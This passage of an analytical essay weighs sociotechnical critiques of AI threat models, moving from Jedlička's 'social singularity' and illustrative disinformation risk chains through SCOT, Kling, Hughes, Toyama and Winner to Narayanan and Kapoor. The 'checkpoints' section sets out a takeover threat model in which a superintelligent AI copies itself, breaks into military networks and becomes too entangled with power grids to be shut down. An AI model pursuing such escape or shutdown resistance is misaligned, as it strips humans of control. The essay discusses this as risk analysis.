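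Jedlička then describes the social mechanisms he thinks are missing, beginning with interpretation. People act on what they believe, and even a false belief can have real consequences. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused it.

Beliefs change history when people organise around them, a process Jedlička calls mobilisation. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. He sees the beginnings of something similar in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Many of the people now at risk from AI are skilled professionals, who may be better placed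 to organise than weavers were. He also expects countermobilisation, in which workers paid by AI companies could join the owners in defending the industry. "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" might then come to define themselves by their opposition to each other.

The machine-breakers only partly support Jedlička's argument, because they mostly lost. The government sent soldiers against them, and textile machinery kept spreading. He acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. Their example shows that a smooth, unopposed transition is unlikely, but not that opposition changes the outcome.

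Another omission is path dependence, in which early choices become very hard to undo. The United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. Jedlička thinks today's decisions about training data, built-in rules, and whether to publish a model or keep it behind a paid service could have similarly lasting effects. That seems plausible, but path dependence does not slow a harmful process down. It is a reason to expect the damage from a bad early choice to last, as Kulveit and colleagues do.

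Political systems differ too. Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is global and permanent, but Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results. The European Union has strong protections for workers and may cope better with job losses. China's Communist Party can control both the deployment of AI and much of the public discussion of it. The United States has left its companies freer than either. These differences would help most with harms that stay within a country, such as unemployment, and much less with a pathogen, which could spread from whichever country had the weakest rules. Dafoe's argument about competition also applies, because a cautious society may struggle to stay cautious if a less cautious rival grows faster.

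The last group of mechanisms comes from psychology. Jedlička cites a study by Nozawa and colleagues of children living with robots that offered touch and warmth but could not speak. Within days, the children bonded with the robots and used them for comfort when separated from their mothers. He infers that talking machines could inspire stronger attachments, and that people who love an AI companion may become a constituency for AI. Reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that feels threatened, could have the opposite effect. Someone who grows up with an AI carer that watches and corrects them may come to hate it.

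Jedlička expects both reactions, but he doesn't say which will be more common or what would lead people to one rather than the other. His whole list has this problem, because mechanisms that can push in either direction widen the range of possible futures without making any particular future less likely. He accepts much of this, saying that his framework expands the space of scenarios and is not a complete predictive model. He leaves it to later research to specify when each mechanism becomes decisive.

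### The social singularity

Jedlička builds on these mechanisms with his own concept of a *social singularity*, a break in the life of a society caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is coming. Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a hypothetical threshold, such as the point at which AI systems begin improving themselves explosively, and they usually assume that the great social upheaval comes with it or afterwards. Jedlička argues that the upheaval could happen years before any machine crossed the threshold, or without any machine ever crossing it.

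A reaction to AI counts as a social singularity only if it is strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. Ordinary protest doesn't count, and neither does a slow regulator. For example, most voters in one country might come to believe that AI companies are three years away from replacing them, and a party might win an election by promising to close the data centres. A rival country, whose leaders believe the same forecast, might take over its own AI companies and double their budgets. The forecast would then have changed the course of AI in both countries, even though no superintelligence exists.

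A prediction of singularity could therefore frighten people into preventing it, or it could be true and ignored, like Cassandra's warnings. Jedlička adds that a government that crushed a revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. He thinks the timing is close to unpredictable, because revolutions tend to surprise even the people taking part in them.

The idea is his best answer to Kulveit and colleagues. In their scenario people lose their leverage as AI replaces them, so a population that waits until machines do all the work will act too late. But people who see this coming can act while they still have jobs, votes and money. They might not, because fear of losing a job in ten years is a weaker reason to strike than losing it this month, and people who disagree about the forecast will find it hard to organise around it.

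The concept is also hard to test. Jedlička doesn't say how large a reaction must be before it counts, so historians might only be able to identify a social singularity afterwards. The concept doesn't support his stronger claims either. He calls the forecasts in these scenarios "rather unlikely", but he has shown only that events are unlikely to unfold as smoothly as the scenarios suggest. A process interrupted by strikes, elections and riots can still end in disempowerment, and he grants that some paths may. He also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often corrected course in time, but that doesn't guarantee they will do so when faced with machines cleverer than we are.

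### Reactions that make things worse

Critics usually use Premise 2 to accuse modellers of pessimism, arguing that a modeller who ignores public reaction will exaggerate the danger. Zachary gives a counterexample. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany seemed interested. The government eventually responded with the Manhattan Project. Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb, but the United States built the weapon the letter had warned about and used it on two cities.

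The letter was not the only cause. The American programme grew slowly until 1941, when British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible. Their report was another warning, and it had a similar effect. An analyst in 1939 who assumed society would stay the same, and considered only what physicists could do with their existing budgets, would have expected the bomb much later than it came.

Critics of AI threat models sometimes make a similar point. Karpf says the pause letter promoted the companies it criticised, since calling a product dangerously powerful helps advertise it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at the broader claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and found no evidence for it. Funding for generative AI had risen nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success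 of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the increase and much of the worry. The advertising effect is possible, but critics have yet to show it, and the Manhattan Project is a much clearer example.

Public reaction can therefore increase or reduce the harm. A threat model without it is missing something important, but we can't tell from the omission alone whether the estimate is too high or too low.

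### What the missing steps are worth

To see how much the omitted steps can matter, suppose a foreign agency wants to use machine-written text to spread a false story about a candidate before an election. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

| Step | What has to happen | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model can write false stories that persuade voters in that country | 0.9 | 90% |
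| Access | The agency gets hold of a model that will do it | 0.5 | 45% |
| Use | The agency puts the stories in front of many voters | 0.4 | 18% |
| Social response | Platforms, newspapers and officials fail to stop or rebut them | 0.3 | 5.4% |
| Harm | Enough voters to matter end up with a false belief they would not otherwise hold | 0.5 | 2.7% |

Somebody who looked only at the capability would put the chance of harm at 90 percent, which is 33 times too high. Improving the model until the first step was certain would raise the overall chance only from 2.7 to 3 percent, while doubling the chance that newspapers and election officials fail would raise it to 5.4 percent. The critique is most persuasive in cases like this, where the capability is nearly certain and most of the remaining uncertainty is about society.

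A threat modeller has two replies. The first is that 2.7 percent is the chance of success for a single route, and the agency could also try other stories or other groups of voters. If it tried twenty independent routes, each with the same chance, the probability that all of them fail would be 0.973^20, or about 58 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds would then be about 42 percent, even with every social step included.

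The other reply is that the steps may be correlated. A country whose newspapers have collapsed is bad at rebutting false stories, and its voters may also be readier to believe them. Suppose the target is equally likely, as far as we know, to be a sturdy country or a fragile one. In the sturdy country, the social response fails with probability 0.1, and harm then follows with probability 0.2. In the fragile one, the figures are 0.5 and 0.8. The averages are 0.3 and 0.5, as in the table. But the two weaknesses occur together, so the true chance of harm by a single route is 3.8 percent, higher than the 2.7 percent we get by multiplying the averages.

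The sociotechnical critic should welcome this second reply, because it shows that institutions can play a decisive role even when the overall risk is high. With the same model and the same attackers, twenty attempts have about a 7 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the sturdy country and about a 78 percent chance in the fragile one.

Such figures are unsuitable as forecasts. Loi and colleagues object that probabilities of unprecedented events are personal judgements collected from experts, and that multiplying them makes guesswork look rigorous. That's fair, but a chain of made-up probabilities can still show where two people disagree. If one puts the social response at 0.3 and the other at 0.9, they can discuss how newspapers behave instead of arguing about the model.

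Multiplying the probabilities of each step makes any detailed scenario look improbable, including the critics' own. Loi and colleagues suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, which could destroy countries' ability to cooperate and leave them unable to deal with threats to their existence. They call this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI, and suspect that it gets less attention because long causal chains are harder to model. They may be right, but if each of the three transitions had an even chance of following the one before, the chance of all three would be one in eight.

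### Whether checkpoints would stop a dangerous system

An optimistic version of the critique treats the missing social steps as opportunities to prevent disaster. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and assemble it from several public statements. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful malevolent computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chair of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice such a machine and turn it off. By 2023, however, he was warning of existential risk from the misuse of AI. Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, and so would have reason to keep us alive until machines could run the whole economy.

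In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, people have five chances to intervene. They can decline to build a superintelligent system, keep control of the resources it needs, stop short of automating the whole economy, deny the system access to weapons of mass destruction, and shut it down if it becomes dangerous. Because people could prevent the disaster at each of these checkpoints, the argument concludes that humanity can prevent it.

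Even if that is true, we can conclude little about risk from it, because people often fail to do things they can do. An outcome that isn't inevitable can still be likely, which is boyd's reason for rejecting the idea that anything might happen. Having five checkpoints is reassuring only if they fail for different reasons. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of failing, a threat gets past all five about 3 percent of the time. If they always fail together, for example because governments are too afraid of their rivals to hold back, it gets past them 50 percent of the time.

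Swoboda and colleagues are doubtful about the four checkpoints that come after someone builds a superintelligence. Such a system would by definition greatly exceed people in almost every kind of thinking, including planning and persuasion. The researchers suggest it could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, copy itself to other computers, and become so entangled with power grids that nobody would dare switch it off.

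Swoboda and colleagues reason exactly as premise 1 describes. They start from a definition of what the system can do and infer that courts, police forces, banks and armies would fail to contain it. If the definition grants the system enough ability, the inference is hard to resist, but the conclusion then rests mostly on the definition. A critic can reasonably ask how much better than people a system would have to be at persuasion before a bank's fraud department stopped mattering, which nobody has measured. Still, the critic can't settle the matter by comparing AI to the printing press, because a printing press can't resist being switched off.

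Their case against relying on the remaining checkpoint, which is not building the system at all, is more persuasive and much more sociological. People would have to recognise a dangerous system before they finished it, and models have sometimes gained abilities that their developers did not predict. Experts would probably disagree about how dangerous it was, and companies competing for profit would have reason to believe the more reassuring experts. Swoboda and colleagues, writing at the start of 2025, add that no leading AI company had joined the pause that the 2023 letter asked for. That is some evidence of how companies respond to an open letter, but much weaker evidence of how they or their governments would respond to a serious accident.

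The two sides partly disagree about how capable AI will become, even when they seem to be arguing about society. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* makes this point about *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems speed up AI research until people lose control of them. The social upheavals that AI is causing now matter a great deal unless you find that kind of argument convincing, in which case they look trivial beside the question of whether any people will be left in a couple of decades. Jedlička thinks *AI 2027* may be closer to reality than the gradual scenarios, because it includes an arms race between the United States and China and the conflicts that come with it.

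At the end of his article, Zachary raises a problem the critics haven't solved. He quotes Langdon Winner's complaint from about twenty-five years ago that the ideas scholars use to explain technological change work well for reconstructing past choices but seem "distinctly impotent" on matters not yet decided. Zachary thinks little has changed since then. Institutions, users and public reaction will almost certainly shape the effects of AI, but a government can't work out from that which institutions will keep working. For that, the critics need a theory of when a society will absorb a new technology.

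## The sociotechnical theory of how technology has its effects

Critics of AI threat models draw on several sociotechnical theories of technology, which historians, sociologists and computer scientists developed between the 1970s and the 2010s while studying things like bicycles, power grids and office software. These theories agree that a technology's social effects can't be predicted from its capabilities alone, but they don't all explain the same thing. The best-known one mostly explains why a machine ends up with a particular design. Threat models are about what happens once people can use the machine, so it matters which theory a critic has in mind.

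### Social construction and the bicycle

*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) set out the approach now called the social construction of technology (SCOT). It took its main rule from the sociology of science, where researchers had begun to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. A sociologist following this rule would look for social causes both for physicists' acceptance of X-rays and for their belief in N-rays, radiation that a French physicist wrongly thought he had found in 1903. She would not explain the first belief by the fact that X-rays exist and the second by prejudice. Similarly, a historian of technology should not say that a design won because it worked best, since people first had to agree on what counted as working.

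Pinch and Bijker's main example is the bicycle. In the 1870s the fashionable machine was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. The rider sat almost directly above this wheel and was likely to go over the handlebars if it hit a brick. Pinch and Bijker think it is hindsight to see the high-wheeler as a clumsy step on the way to the real bicycle. The "young men of means and nerve" who rode it wanted a sport, so a machine that took nerve suited them, while other people thought it was too dangerous to use.

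Pinch and Bijker call each of these sets of people a *relevant social group*, because its members attach the same meaning to an object. They call an object's openness to different meanings *interpretive flexibility*. These different meanings led to different designs. Makers who had the sportsmen in mind built even higher front wheels, while makers worried about safety lowered the wheel, moved the saddle back or put the small wheel in front.

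A relevant group doesn't have to consist of buyers. Some villagers hated cyclists enough to throw stones at them and push sticks into their wheels. Women mattered as a group before many of them rode. In 1885 a magazine told a young woman that cycling was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Manufacturers saw a market, and by 1890 a reviewer of the annual cycle show noticed how many models they had adapted for women. Some possible solutions were social. A woman in a skirt could hardly ride a high-wheeler, but either the machine could change or people could stop objecting to women in trousers.

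The arguments end in what Pinch and Bijker call *closure*, when the groups stop treating the design as a problem. One way to reach it is rhetorical closure, in which somebody persuades people that the problem has gone away. An advertisement for the Facile bicycle promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position made it risky. The other way is to redefine the problem. John Dunlop offered his air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, but most engineers thought it a monstrosity, the public laughed at how it looked, and sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration. Then a racing bicycle with air tyres beat everything else on the track, and serious racers soon used nothing else, because the tyre solved the different problem of how to go as fast as possible.

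By 1898 the modern bicycle, with its low wheels, rear chain, diamond frame and air tyres, was so familiar that nobody needed to describe it. Pinch and Bijker date its invention to the whole period from 1879 to 1898 rather than to a single year.

In this theory, the causes run mostly from society to the machine. Groups give an object meanings, the meanings define problems, and the problems lead to designs. One objection is that the air tyre really was faster, and cyclists could only decide whether that mattered. Pinch and Bijker reply that races were not a natural test, since a racetrack is not much like a road.

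The later history of the recumbent, which the rider pedals lying back, supports them. In 1933 the French cyclist Francis Faure broke the one-hour distance record on one. The next year the International Cycling Union, which governs the sport, adopted a definition of the racing bicycle that excluded recumbents. Speed can't explain why the recumbent disappeared from competition after beating a record, when air tyres won races and took over. Ahmed and colleagues (2014), who apply SCOT to the recumbent, argue that a "super actor" helped prevent other interpretations from taking hold.

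That phrase points to a gap in the original theory. Klein and Kleinman (2002) complain in *The Social Construction of Technology* that Pinch and Bijker treat the groups around a machine as if they were all equally able to influence it. Researchers can use the theory to show that one group's meaning won, but not why. Its method also tends to miss people without influence. Bijker advises researchers to interview a few participants, ask them who else was involved, and continue until no new groups turn up. Participants may not think to name a group that never got near the design process. Klein and Kleinman add that the 1984 version of Bijker's history of the bicycle relied mainly on two sets of customers, but that his 1995 book gave larger roles to manufacturers, Parliament and ideas about gender. The added detail may have improved the history, but the method gives researchers no way to tell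 when their list of causes is complete.

Klein and Kleinman would add the "rules of play", such as patent law or the distribution of money, which give some groups an advantage from the outset. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (Rosen, 1993) similarly argues that SCOT treats a machine's design separately from the wider society and says too little about who the groups are. On Klein and Kleinman's reading, Rosen attributes the constant redesign of mountain bikes to flexible manufacturing methods that appeared in the mid-1970s. Pinch and Bijker described their model from the start as mainly a heuristic. It is useful for deciding what to ask about a machine, but predicting which group will prevail also requires a theory of power.

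### Kling's two models of computing

Rob Kling, of Indiana University, studied what computers did to the organisations that bought them. He called his field social informatics, the study of how people design and use information and communication technology (ICT) in particular institutions and cultures, and with what consequences. *Learning About Information Technologies and Social Change* (Kling, 2000), a revision of a 1999 article, contrasts the "standard" model of computers as tools with a sociotechnical one.

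| Question | Standard (tool) model | Sociotechnical model |
|---|---|---|
| What is a computer system? | A tool | A network of equipment, people and rules |
| What should an analyst study? | The business | The business and its surroundings |
| How does a system arrive? | In one installation | Through a social process that continues |
| How do its effects arise? | Directly and immediately | Indirectly, over varying lengths of time |
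| What part does politics play? | A bad one, or none | A central one, which can help |
| Do people have reason to change? | Yes | Perhaps not, and their incentives may conflict |
| Can working relationships change? | Easily | Only by negotiation, since they involve things like trust |
| What are the social effects? | Big, but isolated and benign | Potentially enormous, well beyond the workplace |
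| How complicated is the setting? | A few facts describe it | Its history, services, people and location all matter |
| Can people spell out what they know? | Easily | Often not |
| Is the supporting infrastructure adequate? | Fully | Only with extra skill and work |

Suppose a hospital buys a program to schedule operations. Someone using the tool model would test the program, find that it makes better timetables than the staff do, and expect waiting times to fall the following month. Kling would ask about the people the program depends on. The nurse who knows that one surgeon always runs late may never have told anybody. The clerks may have no reason to enter cancellations promptly, and senior doctors may refuse to give up their private lists. Someone must also train the staff and fix the printers. Waiting times might fall only after a year of bargaining, or the hospital might end up running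 two timetables.

The tool model that Kling attacked belonged largely to enthusiasts, who expected computers to have benign social effects. He thought the repercussions could be much larger, and anyone worried about AI would agree with him there. Kling (2000), in *Social Informatics*, has a different version of the row on social effects, in which the effects can be benign, neutral and harmful at the same time for different groups. This version is more useful, because the analyst can use it to look for winners and losers instead of asking whether a technology is good or bad.

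His best illustration is a pair of electronic journals launched in 1997. Both had working websites, posted articles for public comment before acceptance, and used peer review. In about three years, the journal on artificial intelligence accepted 58 articles, while the one on the cognitive and brain sciences had six articles posted for review and accepted none. The artificial intelligence journal had a well-known researcher as editor and the backing of a European scientific association, and its authors and readers often knew one another from conferences. A postdoctoral researcher at a minor university had started the other journal, which had no editorial board and a scope that ranged from anthropology to biophysics.

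The comparison shows that working software was not enough. It can't show which missing factor mattered most, because the journals differed in prestige, breadth and personal connections at once. Kling also chose and explained the pair after he knew how each journal had fared.

He gives two accounts of how technology has its effects. In the simpler one, social relationships influence which systems an organisation buys and how it sets them up, and those choices influence the systems' effects. His studies of American city governments led to the idea of *reinforcement politics*, in which computing tends to strengthen whichever group controls it. In the other account, which he calls "highly intertwined", technology and social life make each other what they are. He points out that Indiana University would be 35,000 students foraging for food in the forested hills if it had no buildings, heating,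 food supply or records.

The intertwined account is true in a sense, since a modern university can't exist without machinery, but it is hard to use. Klein and Kleinman object that if technology and society form a seamless web, nobody can say which is the cause and which the effect. They suggest examining one period at a time. This year an office's hierarchy may affect which software it buys, and next year the software may affect the hierarchy. A researcher could check each of these causal claims, even though the influence runs both ways over ten years. Kling allows for this, because he regards intertwining as common rather than universal.

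### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes (1923–2014) thought that the balance between society's influence on a technology and the technology's influence on society changes as the technology grows. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) describes his view of electric power as a system that includes banks and factories as well as generators. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991), he told engineers that anyone who wants to direct technological change has to master politics and economics too. He was an ally of Pinch and Bijker, and edited a collection of essays with them in 1987. According to The New Atlantis' *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes* (2014), all three thought that society and technology shape each other.

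In *Networks of Power* (1983), Hughes compared cities that had access to much the same electrical equipment. In the early twentieth century, Chicago had one dominant electricity company, while London had dozens of small ones supplying current at different voltages and frequencies. The reason for London's fragmented grid was largely political, because its many local authorities guarded their control over supply.

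Once a system is large, people have many reasons to keep it going in the same direction. Investors have money in it, engineers have built careers on it, and customers have bought equipment that works with nothing else. Hughes called this *technological momentum*, and it comes mostly from people protecting their investments. *Momentum*, an essay on the concept, argues that technology's course is not predetermined, but that people are clearly not free to make whatever they please.

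One of Hughes's early examples came from the German chemical industry. Before and during the First World War, BASF built plants that combined hydrogen with nitrogen under high pressure, to make fertiliser and then explosives. After the war, it looked for other uses for its expensive equipment and its experts in high-pressure chemistry. It made methanol, and then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s oil was so cheap that the synthetic petrol couldn't compete, but the company, by then part of the combine IG Farben, had invested too much to give up easily. In December 1933 it reached an agreement with the new Nazi government that guaranteed a price for the fuel. Hughes thought that years of commitment to one process had made a government that wanted home-produced fuel very attractive to the firm, but he did not think the chemistry had made it cooperate with Hitler.

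Hughes's theory therefore reconciles constructivism and determinism. Society has more influence on a system when it is young, so a constructivist history like Pinch and Bijker's should work well for that period. As the system matures, it has more influence on society, and determinism comes closer to the truth. Allan Dafoe also reconciles the two views, but by the scale of analysis rather than the maturity of the system.

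This creates a problem for anyone who wants to steer a technology, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to change early on, when people don't yet know what harm it will do, but hard to change by the time they know. Momentum is a reason to act early, but governments can't infer from it what to do.

### Amplification

Philip Agre, an American information scholar trained in AI, proposed the amplification model in "Real-Time Politics", a 2002 article about the internet and political life. He argued that people adopt a technology to pursue goals and relationships that their institutions have already organised. For example, a party that is good at recruiting volunteers will use email to recruit more, while a party without supporters will have nobody to email. On this view, the internet does little by itself but strengthens existing forces, which can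 then bring about change. The model is broader than reinforcement politics because a technology may amplify a rebellion as well as the people in charge.

Kentaro Toyama came to a similar view after helping to found Microsoft's research laboratory in India, where he worked on technology for schools and other development projects. In *Geek Heresy* (2015) he reports that devices that did well in trials often failed elsewhere, and that they helped mainly where teachers and administrators were already capable. He has also offered a thought experiment in which a well-connected professional and a poor farmer get identical email accounts and a week to raise money for charity. The professional will probably raise far more, because she has richer friends and more practice at writing persuasive letters.

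To illustrate, suppose one group can do 2 units of something useful and a better-placed group can do 10. The next table shows how different kinds of tool would change these amounts.

| Tool | Weaker group | Stronger group | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Triples everybody's capacity | 6 | 30 | 24 | 5.0 |
| Doubles the weaker group's, triples the stronger group's | 4 | 30 | 26 | 7.5 |
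| Adds 4 to everybody's | 6 | 14 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Lifts everybody to at least 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 1.1 |

A tool that triples capacity raises one group from 2 to 6 and the other from 10 to 30. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them grows from 8 to 24, even though nobody designed the tool to favour either group. The ratio stays at five to one unless the stronger group has better access to the tool or more reason to learn it, in which case the ratio grows too, as in the third row. Toyama concludes that it is a mistake to expect technology to make up for weak institutions, and that money often does more good if it is spent on people first.

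Amplification is better understood as a common pattern than as a law, because the kinds of tools it excludes, shown in the last two rows, do exist. Spectacles help people who see badly a great deal and do nothing for people with perfect sight. A pocket calculator brings someone who can't do long division almost level with someone who can. A tool seems to widen the gap between people when their skill multiplies its usefulness, and to narrow it when the tool replaces the skill. Toyama could answer that spectacles still amplify a wish to see, but then the thesis is only about motives and no longer predicts who gains most.

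*The AI Risk Spectrum* starts from the same premise but draws the opposite lesson in its argument about the growing damage one person can do. Suppose the group with 2 units wants to cause a disaster and the group with 10 is trying to stop it. Tripling everybody's capacity increases the defenders' lead from 8 to 24, which makes society safer if safety depends on that lead. But suppose instead that anybody with 5 units can release something that no defence will contain. Tripling then takes the attackers from 2 units to 6, which is enough to release it. Toyama would tell society to strengthen its institutions, while Grey and Segerie's argument suggests restricting the tool. The dispute is about whether harm depends on relative strength or on crossing a fixed threshold.

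Dario Amodei's fear about biological weapons is that an AI model could coach an untrained killer. Such a model would be a tool of the kind in the last row, which supplies a capacity the user lacks. If AI can do this, amplification is the wrong way to explain the danger, and evidence that earlier technologies amplified what people could already do would provide little comfort.

### Where the theories disagree

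All four theories predict that the same technology can have different results in different surroundings, as the same machinery did on the two coal faces Eric Trist studied. They also treat people's choices as causes. But a critic who uses all four at once will find that they conflict.

Amplification takes people's aims as given, while SCOT treats them as part of what changes. A woman who bought a bicycle in 1895 to visit her sister may soon have been taking day trips alone, which she had never thought of doing before. Toyama might say that the bicycle amplified an existing wish for freedom. In Pinch and Bijker's approach, the bicycle and the wish could develop together, which seems closer to what happened. But this approach also makes prediction harder, because an analyst can survey only the wishes people already have.

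Closure and momentum both explain why a design lasts, but closure ends when people stop accepting the design, whereas momentum can keep a system going even then. In a city built around the car, most residents may hate the traffic and still drive, because their homes and workplaces are miles apart and there are no trains.

The theories also have different implications for governments. If Hughes is right, the best time to act is while a technology is young, and the best way may well be to change its design. If Toyama is right, timing matters less and a government should spend its effort on schools, courts and health services, which will determine what any new tool amplifies. A government with enough money could do both, but the theories differ on which would be more harmful to neglect.

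Finally, amplification requires an analyst to measure people's capacity separately from their tools and then multiply the two. Kling's intertwined model implies that this is often impossible. A university's capacity to teach 35,000 students already includes its computers, and there is no sensible figure for what the university could do without them.

### Winner's objections

Langdon Winner, who argued that the atomic bomb requires an authoritarian structure to control it, made a broader case in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" His best-known example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. He wrote that the planner Robert Moses had made them too low for buses, which kept poor and black New Yorkers away from the beach. Later writers have disputed that story. Another of his examples is more useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's secret intentions.

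Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that could harvest a row of tomatoes in a single pass. It cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could profit from it. According to Winner, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the crop increased. By the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The machine suited large farms, though the researchers had not plotted against small ones. An observer who knew its price and what it could do might have predicted who would lose.

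This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks tools are neutral until people use them, so it counts most against amplification. It is less of a problem for Kling. *Social Informatics Education in I-Schools* (Robbin, Hara and Day, 2005), a study of his ideas about teaching, reports that he denied that technology was politically neutral and thought its design created winners and losers.

Even so, the harvester's effects also depended on the size of Californian farms, the availability of credit, and a public university's decision to work on mechanical harvesting. Small growers might have stayed in business if they had shared a machine through a cooperative. Winner's example is therefore consistent with the sociotechnical account, but it weakens the claim that we can learn little about a technology's effects from its capabilities. An analyst who knows the institutions and expects them to stay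 roughly the same can sometimes forecast the direction of an effect from the machine's design.

He also objected to what constructivists choose to study. In *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (1993), he accused them of "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". He argued that they explain why one design beat its rivals, then lose interest just when it begins to affect how people live. Their histories may also leave out the people affected. Farm workers had no part in designing the tomato harvester, so a history of the groups that negotiated over the design could omit them, although they lost the most.

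Pinch and Bijker had already described their aims in a way that largely concedes the point. In *Science, relativism and the new sociology of technology*, a reply to the critic Stewart Russell, they wrote that their approach aimed to explain how technology is socially shaped. That aim is reasonable, but it limits how critics of AI threat models can use SCOT. The bicycle case counts against the autonomy thesis but provides almost no evidence about how bicycles affected village life. A critic who denies that AI's capabilities determine its effects needs to draw on Kling, Hughes or Toyama, or provide evidence of her own.

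### Whether "it depends on context" predicts anything

Kling recalled that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s kept asking whether computers would make jobs better or worse, and whether they would centralise control in workplaces or spread it. The answer, he wrote, was "Sometimes X, and sometimes Y." This is a fair reply to someone who expects the same result everywhere, but no observation could contradict it. Robbin and colleagues say that Kling wanted theory to explain why outcomes are "uncertain and unpredictable". That sounds even worse, because it seems to treat failure to predict as the theory's main achievement.

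Kling did make a bolder, falsifiable claim that the outcome depended on power. Clerks generally fared worse with computers than professionals did. Secretaries sometimes fared better than the women who processed transactions in the back rooms of banks, and Kling thought this was because secretaries had a stronger position.

Suppose a researcher visits ten city governments before they install new computers. In each city, she records whether the central finance office or the separate departments control the computer budget, and predicts that whichever side controls it will gain power. Five years later, she finds that she was right in nine cities. Tossing a coin would get nine or more right only about 1 percent of the time. Her prediction is a specific version of the claim that a technology's effects depend on context, and a low score would have counted against it, whereas the general claim would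 fit any score, including zero.

She has to measure power before the computers arrive. If she infers afterwards that the winners were powerful because they won, no outcome could prove her wrong, and she will have learned nothing. The same problem can arise in SCOT when a historian calls a social group relevant because its favoured design succeeded, since the group's relevance then can't explain the success.

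We can similarly examine what each theory rules out. It would be evidence against SCOT if groups with very different interests kept arriving at the same design. Something like this happens with airliners. Competing manufacturers on different continents build aircraft that most passengers can't tell apart, with swept wings and engines mounted under them, because aerodynamics and fuel prices make most alternatives uncompetitive. Interpretive flexibility seems to be much greater for bicycles than for airliners, and SCOT doesn't predict how much a given technology will have.

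Kling's account would fail if a technology had the same effects in organisations with different rules and distributions of power. Physical harms come closest to this. Lead in petrol damaged children's brains in democracies and dictatorships alike. Institutions still had a large influence, because they decided how much lead people breathed and when the exposure ended. But once a child had inhaled the lead, what people believed about it made no difference. The sociotechnical account should therefore be stronger for harms that work through belief, such as propaganda, than for harms that work through chemistry or infection.

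The theory of momentum predicts that large, established systems are harder to redirect than new ones. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, look like a counterexample. They had been in refrigerators for more than half a century when governments agreed in 1987 to limit them, and rich countries had almost stopped producing them by 1996. Hughes's defenders could say that the system was refrigeration, which continued with a different gas. That's a good answer as long as they define systems the same way in other cases and don't choose each system's boundaries after learning what happened to it.

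Amplification is the easiest of the four to test, because it predicts that people who are already capable will gain more from a new tool than people who are not. If the least capable gain most, the thesis is wrong about that tool.

Variation between countries is also little reassurance when a harm can spread across borders, as a pathogen can. If institutions in 190 of 200 countries would cope with a technology, the harm could still start in the other ten. A critic who has shown that effects depend on context still has to show that dangerous contexts are rare enough, or that other countries can contain the harms that start there.

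## What the sociotechnical account says about AI and where to intervene

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is probably the best-known attempt to apply sociotechnical thinking to AI as a whole. The Knight Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will transform the economy, as electricity and the internet did, but they expect this to take decades. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

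They call the essay a worldview. It describes today's AI, predicts its future and recommends how to treat it. The prediction is harder to test because it partly depends on people taking the advice. They also leave out military AI, so the essay doesn't directly answer Amodei's worry about a dictator with a force of drones.

### Four stages and their delays

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a laboratory result to a social effect into four stages. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay.

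| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers improve what models can do | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Applications | Companies turn models into products | An AI code editor | Making a capable model reliable, and learning what organisations never write down |
| Adoption | People start using the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning and habit |
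| Diffusion | Firms, customs and laws change to suit the technology | Extreme personalisation | Reorganisation, regulation and the need for many people to change together |

Self-driving cars show how long the second stage can take. AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, became better than any human at chess within hours, because losing a game does no harm. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more conditions and collect better data. The process took over twenty years, because a mistake on a public road can kill someone.

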